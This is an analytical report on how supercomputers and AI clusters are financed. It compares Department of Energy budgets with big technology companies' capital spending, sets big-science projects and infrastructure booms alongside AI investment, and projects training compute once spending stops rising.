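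That forecast depends on uncertain prices. The Next Platform guesses that Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028, will have a peak of about 6.8 exaFLOP/s and cost $4 billion, or roughly $590 per teraFLOP/s. At that price, 64-bit computing would have become almost three times as expensive in the four years since El Capitan, which cost about $213 per teraFLOP/s. But the publication also mentions having read that Discovery might cost only $500 million, or about $74 per teraFLOP/s, which would be almost two-thirds less than El Capitan.

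AMD plans a separate chip for scientific computing, the MI430X, so buyers may not have to rely on processors designed mainly for AI. Another option is the Ozaki method, which imitates 64-bit arithmetic by splitting each number into several short pieces. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits. Splitting them into groups of seven gives eight pieces, so one multiplication becomes up to 64 short ones, although a program can skip those too small to affect the result. The method is worthwhile if a chip processes 8-bit numbers dozens of times faster than 64-bit ones, as the newest AI chips do. It suits dense matrix problems but helps much less with simulations limited mainly by memory access.

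## Government budgets and company revenue as sources of funds

The US Department of Energy's Office of Science, which paid for Frontier and Aurora, had a budget of $8.24 billion in fiscal 2025, according to The Next Platform. That budget also covers particle accelerators, other laboratories and research grants. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan about $730 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, largely for chips, data centres and power equipment. This is about 89 times the office's 2025 budget.

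### How a government pays for a flagship

Each year Congress passes an appropriations law that allows the Department of Energy to spend set amounts on specific purposes. A laboratory can't sign a contract for money it doesn't expect Congress to provide, so the department settles on a price long before the machine exists. For example, it set the price range for El Capitan six years before the machine reached the top of the TOP500. If a chip arrives late, the manufacturer bears much of the loss, as Intel did with Aurora.

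The government also pays for some of the engineering. According to *HPC Forecast*, the department supplied about $100 million of development money for each exascale system and spent $400 million over several years on research by manufacturers. The $100 million may be the 20% by which Frontier and El Capitan exceeded their original budgets. If so, each machine cost about $500 million, and the extra paid for design work that the manufacturer could reuse in other products.

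Government supercomputers such as Frontier and El Capitan earn no revenue. Frontier serves scientists and El Capitan serves the nuclear weapons programme, so their replacements have to compete with other public spending. *HPC Forecast* treats spending $500 million every five years as typical. At Frontier's price of $600 million, the same schedule would cost $120 million a year, or 1.5% of the Office of Science's budget.

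A flagship computer takes up about 1.5% of the office's budget, so the office could afford to spend more. Four doublings in cost would raise that share to about 23% and leave much less for everything else. If the price doubled every five years, with each new purchase, four doublings would take 20 years. The cost of leading AI clusters has grown by a factor of 1.92 a year, and at that rate four doublings would take just over four years.

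### How companies raised their plans

Companies revise their budgets every few months. The four largest buyers spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans for 2026 have changed:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
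| Microsoft | At least $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | At least $640bn | $720–740bn |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives matching October figures and also reports up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The four companies' increase since January, about $90 billion, would pay for 150 machines like El Capitan.

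Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's total, up from $128 billion in 2025, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If AI's share of the total has stayed roughly constant, spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 1.78 in a year. With price-performance growing by a factor of 1.4, the companies would be buying 2.5 times as much computing power as in 2025, and spending would account for 63% of that growth, which is close to spending's share in the growth of individual AI clusters.

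Financial analysts' consensus forecast was for AI capital spending to grow 34% in 2026, after 70% in the previous 12 months, according to a Wells Fargo note quoted by Fortune (2026) in January. A week later, the four companies' plans already totaled more than $630 billion, over 50% more than they had spent in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion. Their spending would then grow 37%, about half the rate of 2026, and would account for slightly less than half of the growth in computing power purchased. Such a slowdown is plausible because the sums are now so large, but analysts also expected one last January and were wrong.

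### Cash first, then borrowing

The companies pay for most of this with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and cloud computing. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft still had cash left over, having generated almost $183 billion from its operations in its latest fiscal year.

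Amazon has gone furthest in spending more than its operations bring in. Amazon (2026) reports that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over 12 months, 29% more than a year earlier, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. Purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly because of AI.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet used borrowing and share sales to fund capital spending that exceeded its operating cash flow. Its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow, which left a gap of $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet raised more than four times that gap by issuing $28.7 billion of notes and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. It also stopped buying back its own shares.

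Alphabet's finances are somewhat stronger than the quarter suggests, because unpaid customer bills, stocks of unsold equipment and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow grew by 13% while capital expenditure roughly doubled. Alphabet's plan for the year implies another $63–73 billion of capital expenditure in the last quarter.

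Some spending doesn't appear in these figures yet. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors provide the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay them rent from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that haven't started. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total at $1.08 trillion, with some payments due after 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026, although the commitments also cover energy and equipment that Alphabet will resell.

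The companies justify this spending by the revenue they expect. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Amazon expects sales at AWS, its cloud division, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta's case depends more on falling costs. Its AI product Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, but Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

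### What AI developers earn and what they rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. The cloud companies therefore record the capital expenditure in their accounts, and the two AI developers pay for it gradually from revenue and investors' money.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic's spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2. The hardware in the original Colossus cost about $7 billion to buy.

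Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Spending $6 billion a quarter on computing would use about half of that revenue, before salaries and other costs. So although investors may have paid for much of Anthropic's earlier growth, revenue from customers could have covered its computing bill by May.

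OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 and Anthropic's second-quarter rate add up to about $74 billion a year, a tenth of what the four big companies plan to invest in 2026. The cloud companies do not need to recover each year's investment within that year, because the equipment lasts much longer, and they have many other customers. But they are counting on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing. Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety* reports that OpenAI accounts for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion of future cloud contracts. That is about $281 billion, more than five times OpenAI's 2026 computing budget.

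Some cloud companies also own stakes in their customers. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and owns a stake in the company, on which it recorded gains of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon would lose both revenue and the value of its investment. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year.

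### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic had at least one million. Adding xAI brings the total to somewhat under four million, or 20–30% of the chips then operating worldwide. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used another 15%. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other services. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data, and for Google and Meta it assumes that the laboratories get about half of their parent companies' chips.

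A developer can therefore grow faster than the industry by renting a larger share of the existing chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year up to 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025:

growth in OpenAI's computing = growth in the world's stock × growth in OpenAI's share

4 = 3 × 1.33

OpenAI's larger share of the world's AI computing supplied about 21% of its growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. This source of growth will run out because a share cannot exceed 100%. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing and keep growing at these relative rates, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

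After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, fourfold annual growth would require the industry's capital spending to grow about 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4). Spending that started at $1 trillion would reach $8 trillion in two years, or nearly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

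Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributes the GPU shortage mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. For a developer that rents chips, this increase cancels most of a year's improvement in price-performance.

### The shift from public to private ownership

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and companies owned just under 40%. By 2025, companies owned about 80%, the public sector owned about 15%, and the rest was in mixed ownership. Companies disclose less than governments do, so the true shift was probably larger.

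The leading public machines became 1.9 times as fast each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast. The ratio between these growth rates, 1.42, compounds to about 8 over six years. The ratio of private to public computing power also grew about eightfold, from roughly 40:60 to 80:15. The difference in growth between the largest machines is therefore enough to account for the change in ownership, although companies also built many more clusters than governments did.

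Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment produced better AI, which attracted more users and further investment. Government laboratories lack this cycle because a successful simulation on Frontier doesn't bring in money for a larger successor. A laboratory may use the result to persuade Congress to pay for one, but Congress has many other programs to fund.

Governments have also lost influence over manufacturers. *HPC Forecast* expected China, Japan, the United States and the European Union to each buy one or two exascale machines a year, at about $400 million per machine. Their combined spending would be $1.6–3.2 billion a year, less than half a percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, so manufacturers design mainly for those companies. Universities and laboratories can still rent commercial clusters, but renting more than a few thousand chips is often too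 expensive for academic researchers.

### Solstice and Discovery

The Department of Energy is trying to get larger machines than its budget would buy. It arranged two of them through what it calls public-private partnerships instead of its normal purchasing process. Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, with the cloud company Oracle as the main contractor. Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028, will use AMD processors and should be three to five times as fast as Frontier.

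The Next Platform takes this to mean that the department will commission the machines and rent part of their capacity. It bases this on its guesses that Solstice will cost $6 billion and Discovery $4 billion. Together, they would cost more than the Office of Science's yearly budget. Even spread over five years, the cost would take up about a quarter of the budget each year.

The guess for Solstice is somewhat high but plausible. It comes to $60,000 per GPU, including servers and network, compared with $35,000 for Colossus. If the cost per chip has kept rising by 20% a year, 100,000 GPUs bought a year or two after Colossus would cost $4–5 billion.

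The guess for Discovery is harder to reconcile with other reports. Discovery's smaller companion, Lux, entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes Lux as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. If the $1 billion covers the full cost of both machines, Discovery costs far less than $4 billion and is only a somewhat larger government purchase than El Capitan. If it covers only the government's share, companies may be paying for most of Discovery.

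The distinction matters when measuring the growth of government spending. Suppose Discovery costs $4 billion and the department pays for a quarter of it. The machine would cost nearly seven times as much as El Capitan, but the government's contribution would have risen only about 1.7-fold, and scientists would get a quarter of the computing time. Dividing the whole machine's performance by the government's payment would show a large improvement in price-performance that hadn't happened. The Next Platform expects the department to pay a premium for renting, so it may also get less computing per dollar than it would by buying.

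Sharing a machine also makes the laboratory dependent on demand from AI companies. While demand is strong, a private partner can build a much larger machine than Congress would pay for. If demand weakened, the partner might not build the next machine, and the laboratory would be limited to what it could afford alone.

### The revenue needed for another doubling

How long companies can keep raising their budgets depends on how much revenue the new equipment brings in. If the four largest buyers doubled their capital expenditure again, it would rise from about $730 billion a year to about $1,460 billion.

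Their present businesses couldn't pay for that in 2027. In the year to September 2026, the four had free cash flow of $62 billion after capital expenditure of roughly $640 billion, so their operations generated about $700 billion. (The true figure is a little lower, because some of the capital expenditure takes the form of leases.) Alphabet's operating cash flow has recently grown by 13% a year and Amazon's by 29%. Assuming 20% for the group gives about $840 billion in 2027:

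| Capital expenditure in 2027 | Growth since 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| $840bn (the pace of the third quarter of 2026) | 1.15× | None |
| $1,000bn (Fitzgerald's forecast) | 1.37× | $160bn |
| $1,460bn (another doubling) | 2× | $620bn |

The companies could therefore keep spending at their latest rate without outside money, provided they paid almost nothing to shareholders. They need lenders and investors mainly to increase spending further. If spending doubled in one year, the shortfall would be about twice the value of the bonds that the Bank of England expected the cloud companies to issue in 2026.

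Lenders would want to know whether the equipment could earn its cost back. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networks, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between 7 and 40. Suppose that the other companies divide their spending in the same way, that data centres last 20 years on average, that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue. Repaying one dollar with 10% interest then takes 23 cents a year over six years, or 11.7 cents a year over 20:

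servers = 0.65 × $1,460bn × 0.230 ≈ $218bn a year

data centres = 0.35 × $1,460bn × 0.117 ≈ $60bn a year

revenue needed = ($218bn + $60bn) ÷ 0.6 ≈ $460bn a year

One year of spending at the doubled level would have to bring in about $460 billion a year for the life of the servers, or about $600 billion a year if chips became obsolete after four years instead of six.

Sustaining the doubled level requires much more revenue, because each year's purchases must generate additional revenue. After six years, six generations of equipment would be in use, and together they would have to generate about $2.8 trillion a year. AWS and Google Cloud had combined annualised revenue of about $308 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would have to grow by 44% a year for six years to reach that level.

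That is only slightly faster than Amazon expects AWS to grow in 2027 and 2028, so another doubling is possible, but it would require sustaining an exceptional rate for three times as long, from a much larger base. The comparison is a little too strict, since Microsoft's cloud revenue and Meta's advertising revenue would also contribute. But much of today's cloud revenue comes from services that have little to do with AI and have their own costs to cover.

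### How each kind of spending could stop

Government spending on flagship supercomputers tends to level off, as it has in Japan. Because budgets are set in advance, a bad year more often delays the next machine than stops work on the current one, and some centres have responded by saving for longer. According to *HPC Forecast*, the development costs of leading supercomputers increasingly exceed what most government agencies can fund at current levels.

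Company spending has no fixed ceiling, but it could also fall sharply. Nearly two-thirds of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on equipment, which it can order less of the following year. Investors can change their minds even faster. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October 2026, after the companies had reported their spending and cash flow, though a poor forecast from Intel also contributed. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, as Alphabet has begun to do.

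Long-term contracts would slow a fall in spending. Alphabet can't easily abandon $1.08 trillion of commitments, and Meta will owe rent on its new data centres whether or not it needs them. These obligations would keep some construction going after demand weakened, but they would also leave the companies paying for equipment they no longer wanted. The only cut so far is Microsoft's small reduction of $5 billion in its plan for 2026, made because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. AI spending has not yet had a real downturn, so past investment booms are the best guide to how steep one could be.

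If the four companies returned to their 2024 spending of about $250 billion, their budgets would fall by two-thirds. With price-performance growing 1.4 times a year, they would need just over three years to again buy as much computing power annually as in 2026. Governments would probably benefit from the cut, because weaker demand would tend to lower chip prices.

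## Where spending on big-science projects stopped

One way to judge where AI spending might stop rising is to look at other expensive undertakings, a method forecasters call reference-class reasoning. For example, a planner estimating how long a rail tunnel will take first looks up how long earlier tunnels took, then considers what is unusual about the new one. The method guards against optimism about a particular project, but its answer depends on which past cases the forecaster picks. Government science projects suggest a ceiling for AI well below 1% of national income, while some commercial booms went several times higher.

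### What the largest projects cost

| Project | Peak yearly cost at the time | Share of GDP | Total cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.9bn | 0.4% | $34bn |
| Apollo | $3.0bn | 0.4% | $150bn |
| Superconducting Super Collider | $0.5bn | 0.008% | $25bn (planned) |
| Large Hadron Collider | €0.75bn (average) | 0.006% of the EU's | $14bn |
| ITER fusion reactor | About €1bn (average) | 0.001% of its members' | $29bn (planned) |
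| James Webb telescope | $0.66bn | 0.004% | $13bn |

The figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo are based on Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a report for the US Congress. The Large Hadron Collider's total is the €7.5 billion budget given in Hackaday's *Smashing the Atom* (2020). The amounts for ITER and Webb are approximate. ITER's is the least certain, because its members supply most of the reactor as finished parts instead of money.

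The two crash programmes took about 50 times as large a share of GDP as any of the scientific instruments. Stine points out that both answered a military or political threat, had a single clear goal, and had the government as their customer. These conditions made Congress unusually tolerant. The Manhattan Project's cost rose from a first estimate of $148 million to a final $2.2 billion. In 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department virtually unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

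Funding for both programmes rose fast, peaked briefly and then fell fast, as did funding for American research on energy technology after the oil crisis of 1973. Energy research has cost more in total than Apollo, but annual spending never exceeded 0.1% of GDP, and the budget shrank through the 1980s as oil became cheap again. Federal research spending as a whole has fallen from 2% of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6%, according to ITIF's *Government Funding the Unsung Hero of Innovation and Progress* (2025).

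Flagship supercomputers are closest in cost to the instruments in the table. El Capitan's total price was about 0.002% of US GDP in 2024. AI spending already exceeds most of the table's entries. The Memphis campus that houses Colossus 2 cost $48.7 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a government programme that would pool private computing power and match the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's peak share of GDP. That share, about 0.4%, would be roughly $130 billion a year with US GDP at roughly $32 trillion, less than the $220 billion that Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026.

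### Eighty years of particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are the closest scientific parallel to large computers, because physicists also spent decades building ever more powerful versions of one kind of machine. Physicists usually measure an accelerator's power by its beam energy, in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, and accelerator energies range from millions of electronvolts (MeV) to trillions (TeV).

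M. Stanley Livingston, who helped build the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, later plotted the energy of each new accelerator against its date. The energies grew roughly exponentially, and *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) compares this growth to Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* fits a single exponential to the energies and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress.

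The smooth line combines a series of different machines. Rossi (2019), in *Particle accelerators*, lists the techniques that succeeded one another. In a cyclotron, particles spiral outwards through a magnetic field and get a push from an alternating voltage on every half-turn. As they approach the speed of light, they fall out of step with the voltage. Synchrotrons solved this by adjusting the magnets and the voltage together, which kept the particles in step on a fixed circle. Strong focusing then squeezed the beam into a narrow pipe, so builders could use much smaller magnets for the same energy. Superconducting magnets gave stronger fields without the enormous electricity bill of ordinary ones.

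Colliding two beams head-on gave another large gain. When a beam hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. The energy available for making new particles is

collision energy = √(2 × beam energy × proton rest energy)

A proton's rest energy is about 0.001 TeV, so a 1 TeV proton beam hitting stationary protons yields about 0.045 TeV of collision energy. Two such beams meeting head-on yield 2 TeV, about 45 times as much.

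The Livingston plot converts each collider's energy into the beam that would be needed to match it against a stationary target. As Symmetry's *Deconstruction* explains in a correction, the Large Hadron Collider then scores nearly 100,000 TeV, although neither of its beams exceeds 7 TeV. In these units, doubling a collider's energy quadruples its score. Plain beam energy gives a less flattering record. It rose from about 1 MeV in 1932 to 0.9 TeV at the Tevatron, near Chicago, in 1986, and the Large Hadron Collider has since reached 6.8 TeV:

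growth to 1986 = (0.9 TeV ÷ 1 MeV)^(1/54) ≈ 1.29 a year

growth since 1986 = (6.8 TeV ÷ 0.9 TeV)^(1/40) ≈ 1.05 a year

The beam energy of the leading particle accelerator used to double in under three years, but now takes about 14 years to double. If the old trend had continued, it would now be more than 20,000 TeV.

### The cancelled Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, which the United States planned for Texas, was to have two 20 TeV beams in a ring 87 kilometres around. If it had opened in 1999, as its builders once intended, beam energy would have grown by a factor of 1.27 a year from 1986, almost exactly the earlier rate.

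The Superconducting Super Collider's cost rose while its design energy stayed the same. The Department of Energy's estimate went from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Federal Research* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. A month later, GAO told Congress that the total would exceed $11 billion. The department had left out $1.2 billion that it expected others to pay, and foreign contributions were falling far short. Limits on yearly funding also stretched out construction, which added $1.6–2.4 billion.

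Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993. By then, the builders had spent $2 billion and dug 22.5 kilometres of tunnel, according to *Super Collider*. Critics had argued that the country could not afford both the collider and the International Space Station. The American Institute of Physics reports that 81 of the 113 newly elected House members who voted in the key vote opposed the collider, and that many of them had campaigned on cutting government spending. The American Physical Society's *October 1993* reports that the project had grown out of a cancelled accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

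*Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*, from the European physics laboratory CERN, notes that the Large Hadron Collider then became the only candidate for the next big proton machine. CERN saved money by putting it in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had dug for an earlier collider. The Tevatron kept the energy record until November 2009, 16 years after the vote in Congress, when the Large Hadron Collider reached 1.18 TeV per beam. This was an improvement of only a fifth, though much larger increases followed.

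Budgets were only part of the reason for the slowdown. In a ring, the beam energy depends on how strongly the magnets bend the particles and how gently they need to:

beam energy in TeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in kilometres

The Large Hadron Collider's 8.3 tesla magnets and 2.8-kilometre bending radius give it a beam energy of 7 TeV. Since the Tevatron, nobody has found a way to make stronger magnets or larger rings much cheaper. CERN has studied a successor 100 kilometres around, which could reach about 50 TeV with magnets twice as strong. Even if it opened in 2070, beam energy would have grown by an average of only about 4% a year since 2022. *What can we expect from future accelerators*, a talk from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, had already asked whether exponential growth could continue, and noted that all the progress in electron-positron colliders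 had come from a single technology.

Physicists have meanwhile increased luminosity, a measure of how often particles collide. Raising luminosity is cheaper than raising energy, and operators can often do it with modest upgrades to an existing machine. Physics Today's *Particle beams behind physics discoveries* describes long periods of exponential growth in luminosity and an expected further threefold gain from the Large Hadron Collider's next big upgrade.

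A spending limit does less damage to computing clusters than to colliders, for two reasons. An AI company on a tight budget can buy fewer chips, because half a cluster still does about half as much arithmetic, while a half-finished collider tunnel is useless. More importantly, accelerators had little else to sustain their growth once budgets stopped rising, but chips still get cheaper relative to their speed, so clusters can keep growing on a flat budget.

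### Forecasts that borrowed these ceilings

Several forecasters have used big-science budgets to estimate when AI training would become unaffordable. The earliest, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, began with OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs doubled roughly every 3.5 months. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. The time left is then

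years left = years per tenfold rise × log₁₀(limit ÷ starting cost)

Carey set the spending limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Growth could continue for five to six years before reaching that limit. The limit for companies was $20 billion, about a year of research spending at Amazon or Google, which allowed 3.5 to 4.5 years of growth. A thousandfold improvement in specialised hardware would have added only three or four more years.

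In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a longer-term forecast as part of an attempt to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Leading technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow against market values about ten times as large, so Cotra reasoned that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a single project by 2040. After the project's other costs, about $100 billion would be left for the final training run. Cotra expected spending to eventually reach a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, again based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

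Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, compared the cost of continuing OpenAI's trend with the cost of big-science projects. If the trend continued, the largest training run, at Google's cloud prices, would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and a year of the Apollo program by October 2024. By June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

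| Forecast | Assumed cost of the largest run | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $20bn limit | 2022 to early 2023 | GPT-4 cost about $40m in March 2023 |
| Carey, government | $200bn limit | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | No known run came close |
| Cotra | $1bn | 2025 | Grok 4 cost about $500m in July 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser | $13.25bn if the trend held | May 2023 | The trend had already broken |

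Carey, like Lohn and Musser, was right that a doubling every three or four months could not last, but it ended long before anyone reached the ceilings. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, written in early 2021, found that growth had fallen below the trend at about the time OpenAI published it. Lohn and Musser described the trend as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

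Both forecasts also misstated a spending ceiling. Lohn and Musser gave Apollo's peak as 2.2% of GDP, or $450 billion, but 2.2% was its share of federal spending. The correct share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $82 billion. Carey got 1% for the Manhattan Project by dividing three years of costs by one year of GDP. These mistakes barely affect the forecast dates, because both forecasts assumed costs would rise at least fivefold a year. Correcting Apollo's share makes Lohn and Musser's date eight months earlier. The assumed growth rate affected the dates far more, and it turned out to be wrong.

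Lohn and Musser expected three obstacles, including high prices and limited chip supply. They estimated that 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year, a figure they considered generous, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would occupy all of them for three years. There were shortages, but manufacturers expanded supply fast enough for the world's AI computing capacity to triple in 2025.

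The third barrier was engineering. Large models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them across several and pass intermediate results between chips. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, ran as eight copies, each spread over 280 GPUs in 35 servers. Lohn and Musser thought traffic between processors was arguably the main barrier to larger models. This was the least accurate part of their forecast. Less than four years later, xAI had a cluster of 200,000 chips, compared with the 4,480 that Megatron-Turing's developers reported using.

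Cotra's cost forecast was the closest, within about a factor of two. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* agrees that the spending forecast held up well and concludes that the large error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but was nearer 200%. But the later part of the spending forecast looks too slow. Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to double about every two years after 2025. If it keeps growing by a factor of 2.9 to 3.5 a year, it will pass $100 billion in about 2030, a decade earlier than Cotra forecast.

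Forecasters who started from current costs did worse. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction tournaments, expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4's training cost exceeded that within months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a low scenario in which disappointing progress limits investment in the largest cluster to $30 billion by 2030. Investment in the Memphis campus has probably reached that already, even without counting its buildings.

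### Railways, electricity and telephone networks

The main objection to all these comparisons is that bombs, moon landings and colliders earned no revenue. Legislators paid for them and could stop at any time, whereas an AI data centre can sell what it produces. *HPC Forecast* makes the same distinction with terms from chemistry. Leading supercomputers are "endothermic", since they constantly absorb money from elsewhere, while cloud companies are "exothermic" because they generate it. On this view, the better reference class is earlier infrastructure that private investors built for paying customers:

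| Boom | Peak | Investment as a share of GDP | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | About 7% | Down by around three-quarters by the early 1850s |
| US electric utilities | About 1930 | About 1% | Down by more than four-fifths by 1933 |
| US telecommunications | 2000 | About 1.2% | Roughly halved by 2003 |
| AI (four largest buyers) | 2026 so far | 2.3% of US GDP | |

The historical shares are rough, especially for the 1840s, when no government measured GDP. The AI share is the four companies' planned capital expenditure, about $730 billion, divided by US GDP of $32 trillion. Some of that money pays for warehouses, satellites and data centres abroad, which makes the share too high. But the share also leaves out other buyers, and adding SpaceX's $88 billion would raise it to about 2.6%. The four companies' planned spending is around 0.6% of world output.

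Even after generous deductions, AI investment has probably passed that of the telecommunications boom, but it is still well below investment in the railways. It has also passed 1% of GDP, which Carey and Cotra took as a ceiling, although their ceiling was for the cost of one experiment and the $730 billion covers a whole industry.

In Britain's railway boom, share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising for another two years because companies had already committed to new lines and shareholders had to pay for their shares in instalments. Alphabet's long-term commitments could have a similar effect. The new lines did attract passengers and freight, though less profitably than investors had hoped. In the telecommunications boom, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and several went bankrupt when traffic failed to fill it. Electric utilities' customers used more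 power almost every year until the Depression, yet investment by utilities fell further than investment in railways or telecommunications.

### What customers will pay

Revenue allows a project to spend more, but spending still has a limit. If the four companies' spending reached the railways' 7% of GDP, it would be about $2.2 trillion a year. Their capital expenditure grew by a factor of roughly 1.78 in 2026. At that pace it would reach the railways' level in two years, so even a much higher limit would allow this growth to continue for only a little longer.

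Customers would then have to pay for this investment. If sustaining $1.46 trillion of investment a year requires $2.8 trillion in revenue, then on the same assumptions sustaining $2.2 trillion would require about $4.3 trillion a year, or 13% of US GDP. Buyers outside the United States would provide some of that. But businesses will pay such sums only if AI saves or earns them more, and households can pay only by giving up other purchases. The limit could rise if AI made the economy grow much faster. Carey allowed for this, but calculated that sustaining the 2018 trend for much more than a decade would require output to grow at least tenfold every year.

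Investors also discover this kind of limit later than governments discover theirs. Congress could cancel the Super Collider as its cost rose, while railway and telecommunications companies learned what customers would pay only after building too much. A sharp fall in AI spending is therefore at least as plausible as a long plateau. The excess capacity would also have a shorter life. Railway lines and optical fibre remained useful for decades after their owners failed, but Alphabet expects to use its servers for only six years.

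## Projections of AI training compute once spending stops rising

AI spending has not levelled off yet, so projections of what would follow rest on models, not observation. In the simplest one, a developer's budget and the length of its largest training run both stay constant. Training compute then grows only as fast as price-performance. At Epoch AI's recent estimate of 1.49 times a year,

years per tenfold rise = log 10 ÷ log 1.49 ≈ 5.8

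Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold rise now takes about 1.4 years. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2028 at the recent rate, or in late 2038 if budgets stayed flat.

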